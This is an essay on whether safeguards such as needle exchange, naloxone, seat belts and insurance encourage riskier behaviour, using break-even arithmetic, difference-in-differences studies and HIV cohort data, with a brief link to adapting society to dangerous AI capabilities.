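# Do safeguards encourage risky behaviour? Evidence from harm reduction and its bearing on adapting to dangerous AI capabilities

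## The objection that safeguards encourage risk

Harm reduction is policy that lowers the damage from a risky activity without requiring people to stop it. The standard example is needle exchange, also called a syringe services programme in the US, where staff give people who inject drugs sterile syringes and collect the used ones so that fewer people share needles and pass on HIV. Other examples are handing out naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose if given in time, and running supervised consumption sites, where people take their own illegal drugs near staff who can respond to an overdose. Under prohibition, a government bans the activity and punishes supply or use. The two policies can coexist, as when a city funds a needle exchange while its police arrest people for possessing heroin.

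The National Harm Reduction Coalition, an American advocacy group whose principles appear in Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management*, uses the term more broadly. It also describes harm reduction as a movement for social justice, and holds that it has no universal definition. The narrower sense is easier to test, but a policy can aim to reduce harm and still fail to do so. The National Academies Press' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter from a report on tobacco, says that one usually cannot tell in advance from theory whether a given policy will lower total harm.

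The objection is that a safeguard may not reduce harm, because it makes the activity less frightening and people then do more of it. In 1992 the White House drug-control office criticised an evaluation of the needle exchange in New Haven, Connecticut, writing that handing out needles "facilitates drug use and undercuts the credibility of society's message" that drugs are illegal and wrong (quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Community Views*, 1995). In 2002 Dave Cox, the Republican leader in the California State Assembly, told the governor that selling syringes without a prescription "would send the wrong message about illegal drug use", according to Human Rights Watch. A Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania made a similar objection to naloxone, saying that with the drug around "kids are having opioid parties with no fear of overdose" (quoted in Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Moral Hazard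 of Lifesaving Innovations*, 2018). In July 2025 President Trump ordered his health secretary to keep certain federal grants away from efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use and its attendant harm" (quoted in the National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Understanding Trump's Executive Order on Homelessness*).

Karafiol (2025) makes a milder form of the objection in *Harm Reduction*, a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute. Karafiol accepts most of the health evidence, including that needle exchange reduces HIV and that naloxone reduces overdoses, but still opposes federal funding. Karafiol argues that such funding "might appear to lower the cost of drug abuse", and that voters who would tolerate other people's drug use may not want to pay for it.

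Economists argue that the risk of death discourages heroin use, much as a higher price does. Naloxone lowers that risk, so some people may start, and others may use more or use something stronger. Doleac and Mukherjee point out that we therefore can't tell from theory alone whether deaths will fall, since each use is safer but there may be more uses. Drug users do respond to incentives, even though addiction might seem to rule out careful calculation. Higher alcohol taxes reduce drinking, and when the heroin supply in Australia collapsed and the price jumped, existing users cut their consumption for the long term. It is less clear whether they respond in the same way to a change in the risk of death.

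Critics can raise the same objection against preparing society for dangerous AI capabilities. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. They see it as an advantage that such measures could make the open release of AI models less dangerous. Someone who wants those models restricted could see this as a drawback if better defences encourage misuse, weaken the case for restrictions or lead developers to release more dangerous models.

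### How the dispute arose

Doctors first saw AIDS in people who inject drugs in 1981, and for a few years the problem looked small. When the HIV antibody test became available in 1984 and 1985, it showed that more than half of the people who injected drugs in New York City and Edinburgh had the virus, as did a third of those in Amsterdam (Des Jarlais, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2013, *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV*). The virus was spreading through shared syringes, so supplying clean ones was an obvious thing to try.

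Amsterdam already had a small exchange, which the city had set up in 1984 to curb hepatitis B after a large pharmacy in the centre stopped selling syringes to drug users. The health department expanded it quickly once the HIV results came in. Britain ran pilot exchanges in several cities, evaluated them and then introduced them nationwide.

The United States took much longer to adopt syringe exchanges. Des Jarlais (2017), in *Harm reduction in the USA*, blames a long tradition of condemning intoxication as immoral, together with bad timing. The crack cocaine epidemic had brought much violence to Black neighbourhoods, and few politicians wanted to back anything that seemed to condone drug use. When New York's health commissioner proposed a pilot exchange in 1985, someone leaked the memo to the police, who effectively vetoed it. A pilot opened in 1988, but one opponent called it genocide against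 African Americans, and the city closed it the following year. Also in 1988, Congress barred the federal health department from funding exchanges until its secretary had found them "safe and effective".

Public opinion was more evenly divided than this history suggests. In 1989 and 1990, a Columbia University researcher asked 326 members of Harlem families about needle exchange. The question included the argument that free needles would encourage drug use. The Institute of Medicine reports that 54% supported exchange anyway, while 40% opposed it, most of them strongly.

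### Moral hazard and risk compensation

People often call this objection "moral hazard", but the name only sometimes fits. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance, where its meaning was unclear from the start. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) cites a writer of 1885 who found in it "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Some insurers meant people who burned down their own property for the payout, and others meant ordinary carelessness. Economists later settled on changes in behaviour that insurance causes and that the insurer does not detect. For example, an owner with no intention of committing arson might skip an expensive fire-protection system because the building is insured. Paul Krugman's version, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard*, is that one person decides how much risk to take and someone else bears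 the cost if things go badly. Moral hazard, then, is taking more risk because someone or something else will absorb part of the loss.

Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels better protected, as when a driver speeds up after putting on a seat belt. It can occur even when people bear the loss themselves. Adolph, in *Misapplying Moral Hazard*, objects to the common remark that people need "skin in the game" to behave responsibly, because a driver wearing a seat belt can still be injured or killed, and no payment can compensate someone who has died. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, likewise think "moral hazard" may be a misnomer in many cases, because often no government or other authority shields anyone from the consequences.

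By this standard, the title of Doleac and Mukherjee's paper is slightly off. They apply the model from Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety to naloxone, and most of the effect they describe is risk compensation, because a person who injects heroin with naloxone in the next room can still die. The effect also involves some moral hazard, because other people pay for the rescue. The paper quotes a police officer in Dayton, Ohio, who complained of reviving the same man 20 times.

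This distinction affects how far the behaviour is likely to go. Someone who takes more risk because they have a seat belt or naloxone still has a strong personal reason to limit that risk, though they may misjudge how well the safeguard works. If the loss falls on strangers, that reason is weaker or missing.

### Whose behaviour might change

Most of the argument is about the person taking the risk, such as someone who injects drugs, drives or has sex. The National Academies Press chapter lists several ways that person might respond if the activity seems less dangerous. People who would have avoided it may start, current users may put off quitting, former users may relapse, and anyone may do more of it each time or do it more often. People's beliefs about the danger matter as well as the danger itself, so the worst safeguard could be one that works badly but has a good reputation.

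Naloxone might also change how suppliers behave. At the hearing where the Pennsylvania senator spoke, a state representative said that drug dealers were throwing parties with naloxone on hand. If dealers limit the danger of what they sell at all, it is presumably because a customer who dies stops buying and the death may draw the police. Naloxone weakens both reasons. This is much closer to true moral hazard than anything the customer does, because the dealer does not bear the risk of the overdose.

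The objection also applies to the government, which has to decide whether to keep a ban. The drug-control office's complaint about "society's message" was partly about this. The argument is that if officials hand out needles, the public will take the law less seriously, and the ban may eventually be lifted. Climate policy has had a similar dispute. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, describes how policymakers once avoided discussing adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls, because they feared it would draw attention away from cutting emissions. That fear faded, and adaptation is now an accepted part of climate policy, but Lin thinks the worry is justified for geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate.

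Jebari and colleagues disagree with this framing. An insurer can do little except set the terms of the insurance, but a government has many instruments and can strengthen one while adding another, so it can both build the sea wall and tax carbon. They also note that a sea wall could make climate change more vivid to the people living behind it, and so increase support for cutting emissions. Their reply shows that a government need not trade one policy for the other, but not that governments will avoid doing so.

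Evidence about one of these actors is only weak evidence about the others. For example, a survey of people who inject drugs, taken before and after a needle exchange opens, can show whether they inject more, but not whether the legislature will repeal the drug laws ten years later.

### How large the change has to be

Whoever's behaviour changes, a safeguard can survive a good deal of it. The National Academies Press chapter takes its basic formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter: total harm is the harmfulness of each use, times the number of uses per user, times the number of users. The last two multiply to give the total number of acts. Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm per act by a fraction *s*, and the number of acts then rises by a fraction *b*. If the old level of harm was 1, the new level is

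(1 + *b*)(1 − *s*)

The safeguard backfires only if this comes to more than 1, which requires

*b* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

Had nobody changed their behaviour, the safeguard would have removed a fraction *s* of the harm. The extra acts put back *b*(1 − *s*). The behavioural offset, meaning the share of the expected benefit that people lose by taking more risk, is therefore

*b*(1 − *s*) / *s*

| Cut in harm per act (*s*) | Rise in acts needed to cancel the benefit | Change in total harm if acts rise by 10% | Share of benefit lost if acts rise by 10% |
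|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | −23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 100% | −45% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 900% | −89% | 1% |

A safeguard that halves the danger of an activity increases total harm only if people do the activity more than twice as often. If they do it 10% more often, they lose a tenth of the safeguard's benefit. If the safeguard removes nine-tenths of the danger, they would have to do the activity more than ten times as often to increase total harm. Weak safeguards are the main concern, because a fairly ordinary rise in activity could cancel their benefit.

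Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people adjust their behaviour to keep their level of risk constant, an idea known as risk homeostasis. On this theory, the benefit of a safeguard would always disappear, because *b* would equal the break-even value however good the safeguard was. This is a very strong prediction, since it implies a tenfold increase in activity in the last row of the table.

The formula assumes that the extra acts are as dangerous as the old ones, but they may be more dangerous. If naloxone halved the chance of death per dose, but users moved to stronger doses that were 20% more deadly, the chance of death per dose would fall by only 40%, and the break-even rise would drop from 100% to 67%. A person whom naloxone saves may also go on using drugs, which raises the number of acts although nobody has become less careful. Opponents of a programme might count those extra acts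 against it, even though they happen only because the person survived.

A bigger problem is that *s* can differ from one person to the next. Some of the harm from a risky activity is an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who chose the activity. Suppose a safeguard halves the danger to users but does nothing for bystanders, and activity rises by 10%. Total harm to users falls by 45%, while harm to bystanders rises by 10%. The break-even point for bystanders is zero, because any rise in activity increases the harm to them. A policy can therefore pass the test on total harm while leaving some people worse off, so it matters who bears the residual risk, the danger that remains once the safeguard is in place.

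### Three claims in one objection

People who say that safeguards encourage risk may mean that some offset exists (*b* is above zero). This modest claim is often plausible, but it doesn't justify dropping a safeguard that still does more good than harm. Or they may mean that the offset cancels the benefit, which requires *b* to pass the break-even value. Evidence for the first claim supports the second only if the increase in risky behaviour is large or the safeguard is weak.

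Or they may mean that more of the activity is bad even if total harm falls. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, describe people who would object to an adult freely taking a drug that carried no risk to anyone. These people want to reduce the number of users. American policy long took the same view. The national drug strategy of 1989 made lowering overall drug use its highest priority, and by that measure any increase in use is a failure, even if deaths and infections fall.

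Drug use and the harm it causes can move in different directions. Caulkins and Reuter point to American figures showing that the number of people who reported using cocaine fell sharply while emergency-room visits involving cocaine rose steeply. Fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year said they had sought emergency help for drug use, so visits by a small group of heavy users could increase while a much larger group of casual users quit. They recommend that governments aim to minimise total harm, with reducing use as one of the main ways to do so. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), similarly distinguishes between discouraging an activity, getting people to do less of it and making it less harmful, and argues that a government can pursue all three together.

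The moral version of the objection can go further. The Institute of Medicine contrasts people who weigh harms, and may accept a lesser evil to prevent a greater one, with people who believe that if injecting drugs is immoral, nobody may help with it in any way. On the second view, supplying the needle is wrong even if drug use does not rise. Studies of drug use can test whether *b* is positive and how large it is, but their results have no bearing on this objection.

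## Seat belts and how behavioural offsets are measured

The modern argument over behavioural offsets began with cars. According to the economics website Econlib, in the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit several safety devices. These included seat belts for every occupant, padded dashboards, dual brakes, windshields that were harder to break through and steering columns that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected that these studies were based on the assumption that people would drive the safer cars just as they had driven the old ones.

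### Peltzman's claim of a full offset

For Peltzman, a driver trades safety against speed and thrills, and a safer car makes the trade cheaper. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, an online textbook chapter, turns this idea into a small model. The driver picks a risk of having an accident, *r*, between 0 and 1. How hard they can drive at that risk is *S* × *r*, where *S* stands for the car's safety features, and their satisfaction is

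(1 − *r*) × *S* × *r*

Since *S* only multiplies the whole expression, the best choice is *r* = ½ for any *S*. If engineers double *S*, the driver drives twice as hard and has accidents as often as before. This is the constant risk of Wilde's theory, and here it follows from weighing pleasure against danger. But the result depends on the formula. A driver with slightly different tastes would keep some of the extra safety, so we need data to find out how large the offset is.

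Peltzman worked mainly from published death figures, relating their trend to economic and other variables. In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, so that they could compare it with the actual rate. The assistant couldn't find any benefit. Peltzman concluded that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Over time, fewer car occupants had died, but more pedestrians had, and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if people in safer cars were driving more dangerously. The pattern did not appear when Peltzman compared different places instead of different years. He was more cautious in a monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which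 describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

The claim of a full offset depends on the forecast of deaths without the rules. If 120 people would have died without the rules for every 100 who did die, a forecast of 100 would hide the entire benefit. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations, found them unstable and judged them useless for prediction. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, dropped some of its proxy measures, and concluded that regulation had reduced deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the direct effect of the devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated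 Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset.

Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He stands by the theory, and thinks the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in particular cases.

### Difference-in-differences

Peltzman needed a forecast because the federal rules applied in every state, leaving none for comparison. When states pass laws at different times, researchers can use the states that have not yet acted as a comparison group. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not.

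Suppose that one state passes a seat-belt law and another does not, and that we want to know whether belted drivers endanger pedestrians. These are invented figures for pedestrian deaths per million people:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that passed the law | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| State that did not | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Difference | 10 | 11 | +1 |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in deaths in the two states. Pedestrian deaths fell by 4 per million in the state without a law, so we assume that without its law the first state would have seen the same fall, from 30 to 26. The actual figure was 27, so the estimated effect of the law is one extra pedestrian death per million. Someone who looked only at the first state would miss this offset, because deaths fell there. Comparing only the "after" figures would attribute 11 extra deaths to the law,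 although the gap was already 10 before the law.

That calculation assumes parallel trends. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (Kung, Martin and Lok, 2026) defines this as the assumption that the expected change over time would have been the same in both groups if nobody had adopted the policy. The two states may start at very different levels, as they do in the table. With many states and years, researchers usually run a regression that gives each state its own level and each year its own shift, and estimate what the law adds.

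### Seat-belt laws

The first US law requiring people to wear seat belts took effect in New York in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used these laws to test Peltzman's theory. They had death counts for every state from 1983 to 1997, and belt-use figures from observers who stood at intersections and looked into cars.

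The study splits traffic deaths into two groups. About 35,000 car occupants died each year, and belts could affect that number by protecting occupants and by changing how people drove. About 5,000 more deaths each year were of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts don't protect this group, so if more of them die as belt use rises, drivers have probably become less careful.

In a simple comparison between states, higher belt use went with more deaths among both occupants and non-occupants. This is probably because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so the pattern is weaker support for Peltzman than it looks. Cohen and Einav think this reverse causation explains why some earlier studies found an offset. Once they allowed each state its own baseline death rate, higher belt use went with fewer deaths among occupants, and the estimate for non-occupants also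 became negative.

Belt use could still respond to danger within a state, for example if a bad year led officials to promote belts. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, a technique called instrumental variables. If a law raises belt use by 20 percentage points and cuts occupant deaths by 4%, each additional point of belt use cuts deaths by 0.2%. This works only if the law affects deaths through belt use alone, so a general road-safety campaign launched alongside it would bias the estimate.

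By this method, each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Doleac and Mukherjee later cited the study as showing that the offset is small compared with the benefit. But Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant offset, and their estimate is imprecise. On average, belt use rose from 31% just before a law to 48% just after. For a rise of that size, their estimate implies a fall of about 2% in non-occupant deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 9%.

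A 9% rise would mean about 450 more deaths a year among non-occupants. The same rise in belt use would prevent roughly 2,000 occupant deaths, even after subtracting any drivers and passengers killed in extra crashes by belted drivers. So the laws saved lives overall even at the worst end of the range, although the study can't rule out that pedestrians were worse off.

In one analysis, however, Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, leaving out belt use, and found that non-occupant deaths were about 9% higher under laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. The increase disappeared in a different version of the regression. They doubt that it reflects careless driving, but they could not explain it.

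Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, against an official estimate of 5,536. They attribute the gap to how the official calculation measured belt use, not to a behavioural offset. The calculation took its figures from drivers in fatal crashes rather than from roadside observation.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and a newer statistical method. The laws with stronger enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, counts this as a success. The result supports the claim that belt laws protect people in cars, but provides little evidence about pedestrians.

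### Insuring drivers against what they owe to others

Liability insurance pays what a driver owes to people they injure, but unlike a seat belt, which protects the driver's body, it prevents no injuries. In the break-even formula, *s* is therefore zero for physical harm, so any increase in careless driving leaves more people hurt. Insurance does let victims collect money that an uninsured driver might not have.

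Insurance also creates different incentives from seat belts. An insured driver who speeds can still die, as a belted one can, but the insurer pays much of any claim from people the driver hits. This is moral hazard in the strict sense. It would also apply to a company insured against harm to outsiders, though the company, unlike the driver, doesn't risk physical injury.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, looked for this effect in US states between 1970 and 1998, when most states made car insurance compulsory. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. Using these laws as Cohen and Einav used seat-belt laws, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2%.

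This effect is so large that it is hard to take at face value. If the 1% of drivers who become insured had been causing 1% of road deaths, they would have to cause three times as many as before to raise total deaths by 2%. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers may be riskier to begin with, which would make the jump less extreme, but it would still be a big change for people whose own lives are at stake.

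The direct evidence on the laws is also weaker. If the laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 points and each point raised deaths by 2%, deaths should have risen by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths with and without the laws, their main estimate was a slight fall that was not statistically significant, and they call the results "somewhat equivocal". They explain this by saying that people who stayed uninsured, which was now illegal, drove more carefully to avoid attention. The years covered may also explain some of the discrepancy, since their figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976.

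They found a clearer effect from no-fault laws, which make each driver's own insurer pay for that driver's injuries and limit the right to sue the other driver. These laws raised deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if applied nationwide. When the analysis covered only the few years around each law's passage, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though this test used far less data.

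Cohen and Dehejia note the contrast with seat belts, but leave open whether it comes from the kind of loss drivers no longer face or from other features of the laws. The pattern fits the distinction between moral hazard and risk compensation, but it is based on two groups of laws, and the evidence for one of them is weak.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Legislators often act because harm is already rising, which breaks the assumption of parallel trends. Suppose overdose deaths are rising each year by 5 per 100,000 people in one state and by 2 in another, and only the first passes a law to make naloxone easier to get. If the law prevents one death per 100,000, deaths there still rise by 4. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other state's 2, so the law wrongly appears to have caused two extra deaths per 100,000.

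Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the law. Cohen and Einav did this and found no sign that rising deaths had prompted seat-belt laws. The timing seems to have depended more on crowded legislative calendars, and opponents argued mostly about individual rights and discriminatory policing. Overdose laws are less likely to pass this test, because states adopted them in response to an epidemic.

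A second problem arises when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows. For example, a law might prevent one death per 100,000 people in its first year and three in its second. One state passes it in 2014 and another in 2015. From 2014 to 2015, the law reduces deaths per 100,000 by two in the early state and by one in the late state. If a regression uses the early state as the comparison for the late one, the law appears to cause one extra death per 100,000 in the late state, even though it saved lives in both states.

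Kung and colleagues found what looks like this error in data on prosecutions that charge people with homicide for supplying the drugs in a fatal overdose. These prosecutions are a form of prohibition rather than a safeguard. A standard regression with a single effect for all years estimated the risk of overdose death at 1.06 times what it would otherwise have been, or slightly higher. When they let the effect vary with the time since a state's first reported prosecution, the same data gave an average of 0.74, a large reduction. Statisticians have since developed methods that avoid the faulty comparisons, and Anderson and colleagues used one of them for seat belts.

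States also tend to adopt related laws together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Nearly every state that adopted no-fault insurance made insurance compulsory at about the same time, so Cohen and Dehejia had to set aside many states and years to separate the two effects. Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues (2021), in *When effects cannot be estimated*, describe a worse case in naloxone access laws, the state laws that make naloxone easier to obtain, carry or administer. Good Samaritan laws give some legal protection to people who call for help at an overdose, and 31% of states adopted one in the same year as their naloxone law, while 63% did so within two years. A study that ignores the Good Samaritan law attributes the effects of both laws to the naloxone law.

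By 2017 every state had a naloxone access law, so no states were left to compare with the last six to adopt one. Rudolph and colleagues also estimated how likely each state was to have no such law, given its circumstances. By 2016 this probability was below 1% for more than 40% of states. Estimating what would have happened in these states without a law therefore means guessing about a situation that hardly appears in the data.

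They therefore asked only what would have happened if each state had passed its law one year later. The estimate was 1.51 more opioid deaths per 100,000 people in 2018 (confidence interval −0.16 to 3.18). They present this as a demonstration of the method and warn against reading it as the effect of the laws, partly because a state's policy may affect overdoses in neighbouring states.

Finally, passing a law does not by itself make people obtain or use a safeguard. Seat-belt laws raised belt use by 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, and by 22 points where they could stop drivers for the belt alone. Most people did not change their belt use, because they already wore one or kept refusing to. Even if everyone who started wearing a belt had also started driving recklessly, the effect would have been diluted in the state's figures. Cohen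 and Einav could correct for this because they knew how many people wore belts. Doleac and Mukherjee had no comparable figures on who had naloxone, so they used Google searches for "naloxone" as a proxy and found that the laws raised them by 7%. A search shows interest in the drug, but does not show that the person has it at hand.

### Outcomes that rise without any change in behaviour

Researchers can seldom observe risky behaviour directly, so they count something related to it, such as emergency visits. A successful safeguard can push these counts up by itself. Suppose there are 100 overdoses a year in a town, of which 10 are fatal. A safeguard then halves the deaths:

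| | Fatal | Non-fatal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| With the safeguard | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Non-fatal overdoses have risen by 5.6%, although nobody is using more drugs. A study that counted only non-fatal overdoses would report this as an offset. In general, if a fraction *f* of overdoses are fatal and the safeguard cuts deaths by a fraction *s*, non-fatal overdoses rise by

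*f* × *s* / (1 − *f*)

The distortion is large only if the event is often fatal. If 1 overdose in 100 were fatal, halving deaths would raise the non-fatal count by 0.5%. Very few car accidents kill anyone, so the distortion can't explain much of the increase in non-fatal accidents that Peltzman reported.

Counting all overdoses removes this distortion only in the first year, because the five people the safeguard saved may overdose again. Suppose everyone in the town who survives an overdose has another the following year, and 10 new people join them each year. Without the safeguard, the total stays at 100 a year. With it, the total rises to 105 in the second year and about 110 in the third, again with no change in how anyone behaves.

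If nobody ever quit or died of anything else, annual overdoses would rise towards 200 over several decades. With one in 20 fatal instead of one in 10, annual deaths would return to 10, but each person would survive twice as many years of drug use on average. The assumptions are extreme, but the example shows that even a count of deaths can mislead over a long enough period, because it leaves out the extra years of life.

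Doleac and Mukherjee recognise this survivor effect, which they call "mechanical", but say they cannot separate it from moral hazard, so their estimates combine the two. The combined figure may be the useful one for planning hospital beds, but it does not show whether naloxone makes people more reckless.

Other counts also have problems. A Good Samaritan law encourages people to call an ambulance, so it can increase emergency visits even if the number of overdoses stays the same. Arrest counts depend on police activity. Road accidents are hard to count because police may never hear about minor ones. Rudolph and colleagues suggest studying the share of overdoses that are fatal, which would show whether overdoses had become less dangerous, but non-fatal overdoses often go unrecorded.

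### Self-reports, blinding and imprecise results

The alternative is to ask people what they do, but they tend to overstate how safely they behave. Cohen and Einav compared roadside counts of belt use with a telephone survey, which gave noticeably higher figures. The two sources rose and fell together, so the survey was better at showing changes than levels. But a survey shows changes accurately only if people exaggerate by a constant amount. Someone who has just been told by a health worker not to share needles may become more reluctant to admit to sharing, which would make the programme seem to have improved their behaviour more than it did.

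Randomised trials solve many of the problems of comparing states, but they can hide an offset in another way. In a blinded trial, some participants get the real treatment and the others get a dummy, and nobody knows who has which. This is a good test of whether a medicine works, but if people take more risks because they feel protected, both groups will do so equally and the comparison will show no difference. Participants may also stay careful because they know they might have the dummy. Measuring an offset requires participants to know that they are protected, for instance in an open trial that gives some of them the treatment immediately and others later. Researchers have run both kinds of trial on PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis), medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent infection, and only the open ones bear directly on risk compensation.

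A study of any design may be too small to detect an offset. "No significant increase" means only that the data are compatible with no increase, and they may also be compatible with a large one. Antonelli, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive models for panel data causal inference*, point out that the usual methods have limited power to detect the effects of state opioid policies. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as much independent data, and studies of state policies have only 50 states to draw on.

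An imprecise result can still be useful if one compares its interval with the break-even point. Suppose a study estimates that a safeguard changed the amount of risky activity by −5%, with an interval from −25% to +15%. If the safeguard halves the harm per act, activity would have to double to cancel the benefit, and the study rules that out. Even a 15% rise would remove only 15% of the benefit. If the safeguard cuts the harm per act by only a tenth, the break-even point is a rise of 11%, which lies inside the interval, so the study cannot show whether the safeguard does more harm than good. In both cases, the study also cannot rule out extra harm to bystanders whom the safeguard does not protect.

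## Needle exchange and drug use

A shared syringe carries blood from one person to the next. Suppose ten people use a needle before it is thrown away. Nine of them inject with a needle that somebody else has used. If an exchange takes the needle back after two people, only one of them does, so the share of injections that could pass on HIV falls from 90% to 50%, even if everyone injects as often as before. A larger supply of sterile syringes would bring that share closer to zero.

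Opponents predicted that people would inject more, but *Assessing the Efficacy of Needle Exchange Programs*, a paper on how to evaluate exchanges, also lists ways an exchange could reduce drug use. Staff might help clients get into treatment, and the mere presence of an exchange might convince people that the danger of HIV is reason enough to stop injecting.

Clean needles don't make the drug itself safer, so in the break-even formula *s* may be large for HIV but is zero for overdose, unless the exchange also supplies naloxone or teaches people to avoid overdosing. If people inject more because they no longer fear HIV, even a small increase will lead to some overdose deaths. Research during the AIDS epidemic concentrated on HIV, so for a long time there was little evidence about this effect.

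### Higher HIV rates among people who used exchanges

Opponents found support for their view in two Canadian cities. *High-Rates of HIV-Infection Among Injection-Drug Users Participating in Needle Exchange Programs* (Bruneau et al., 1997) covers 1,599 people who injected drugs in Montreal, enrolled between 1988 and 1995. About 11% already had HIV, and 89 of the others caught it during the study. The estimated chance of infection was 33% for people who used an exchange and 13% for people who did not. A large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for many differences between the groups. In one comparison, people who consistently used an exchange had 10.5 times the odds of infection (confidence interval 2.7 to 41).

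An earlier study of 1,000 people in Vancouver had also found more HIV among exchange users. Kent, writing in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reports that Americans took this to mean that exchanges spread the virus. In 1998 Barry McCaffrey, who was in charge of US drug policy, cited research from both cities in a letter to Congress. Julie Bruneau and Martin Schechter, who had worked on the Montreal and Vancouver studies, objected in *Needle Exchange in Vancouver/Montreal Worked*, a New York Times opinion piece, that officials had misread their research. They argued that the exchanges were in inner-city neighbourhoods and attracted the people at greatest risk. *Clean Needles May Be Bad Medicine*, in the Wall Street Journal, replied that Bruneau's study had already corrected for this.

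The reply is fair, but statistical adjustment corrects only for differences that researchers have measured. The epidemiologist David Vlahov, quoted in POZ's *What's The Point*, pointed out that the Montreal exchange opened for limited hours late at night in the city's red-light district, while people in the comparison group could get sterile needles from pharmacies. Those who depended on the exchange may have been in more danger than their questionnaire answers suggested. Vlahov's explanation is plausible, but the Montreal data alone cannot confirm it.

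Schechter and colleagues (1999) tested the same explanation more directly in Vancouver in *Do needle exchange programmes increase the spread of HIV*, following 694 people who injected drugs and did not have HIV. Over 15 months, 11.8% of those who visited the exchange at least weekly became infected, compared with 6.2% of the rest. The frequent visitors were younger and more likely to have unstable housing, inject cocaine often, sell sex, have been in jail recently and inject in "shooting galleries", where people gather to take drugs. A statistical model based on characteristics like these predicted 48 infections among the frequent visitors, and there were 47. Such characteristics, rather than the exchange itself, therefore explain almost all of the
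higher infection rate.

The researchers also examined whether the exchange brought people together who then shared needles. Of 498 people who answered a question about where they had met new sharing partners, one named the exchange. Frequent visitors reported no more risky behaviour at their first follow-up than when they joined the study.

A larger study of Vancouver drug users supports this conclusion less firmly than its summary suggests. In *Frequent needle exchange use and HIV incidence in Vancouver, Canada*, Wood and colleagues (2007) recruited 1,035 people and found that 18.1% of daily exchange users contracted HIV over four years, against 10.7% of the others. Among people who injected cocaine every day, 23.2% of daily exchange users and 16.8% of the others contracted HIV. Among everyone else, the rates were 11.4% and 9.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Wood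 and colleagues concluded that the daily exchange users' higher risk explained the original gap.

But among the cocaine injectors the gap had shrunk only from 7.4 percentage points to 6.4, and statistical significance is harder to reach in a smaller group. After a fuller adjustment, daily exchange users became infected at 1.41 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.95 to 2.09), which is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the rate. The earlier study's evidence about sharing partners makes a harmful effect unlikely, because it is hard to see how else a supply of clean needles would spread HIV.

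The exchanges may have been too small. According to POZ, an HIV magazine, Bruneau and Schechter estimated that drug users in the two cities needed 10 million clean needles a year and were getting 2.5 million. Cocaine wears off quickly and people may inject it many times a day, so someone could visit an exchange every day and still run out. Hankins (1997), an epidemiologist in Montreal, warned that exchanges might work less well for people who inject cocaine. An exchange that supplies too few needles can fail to stop an outbreak without contributing to it.

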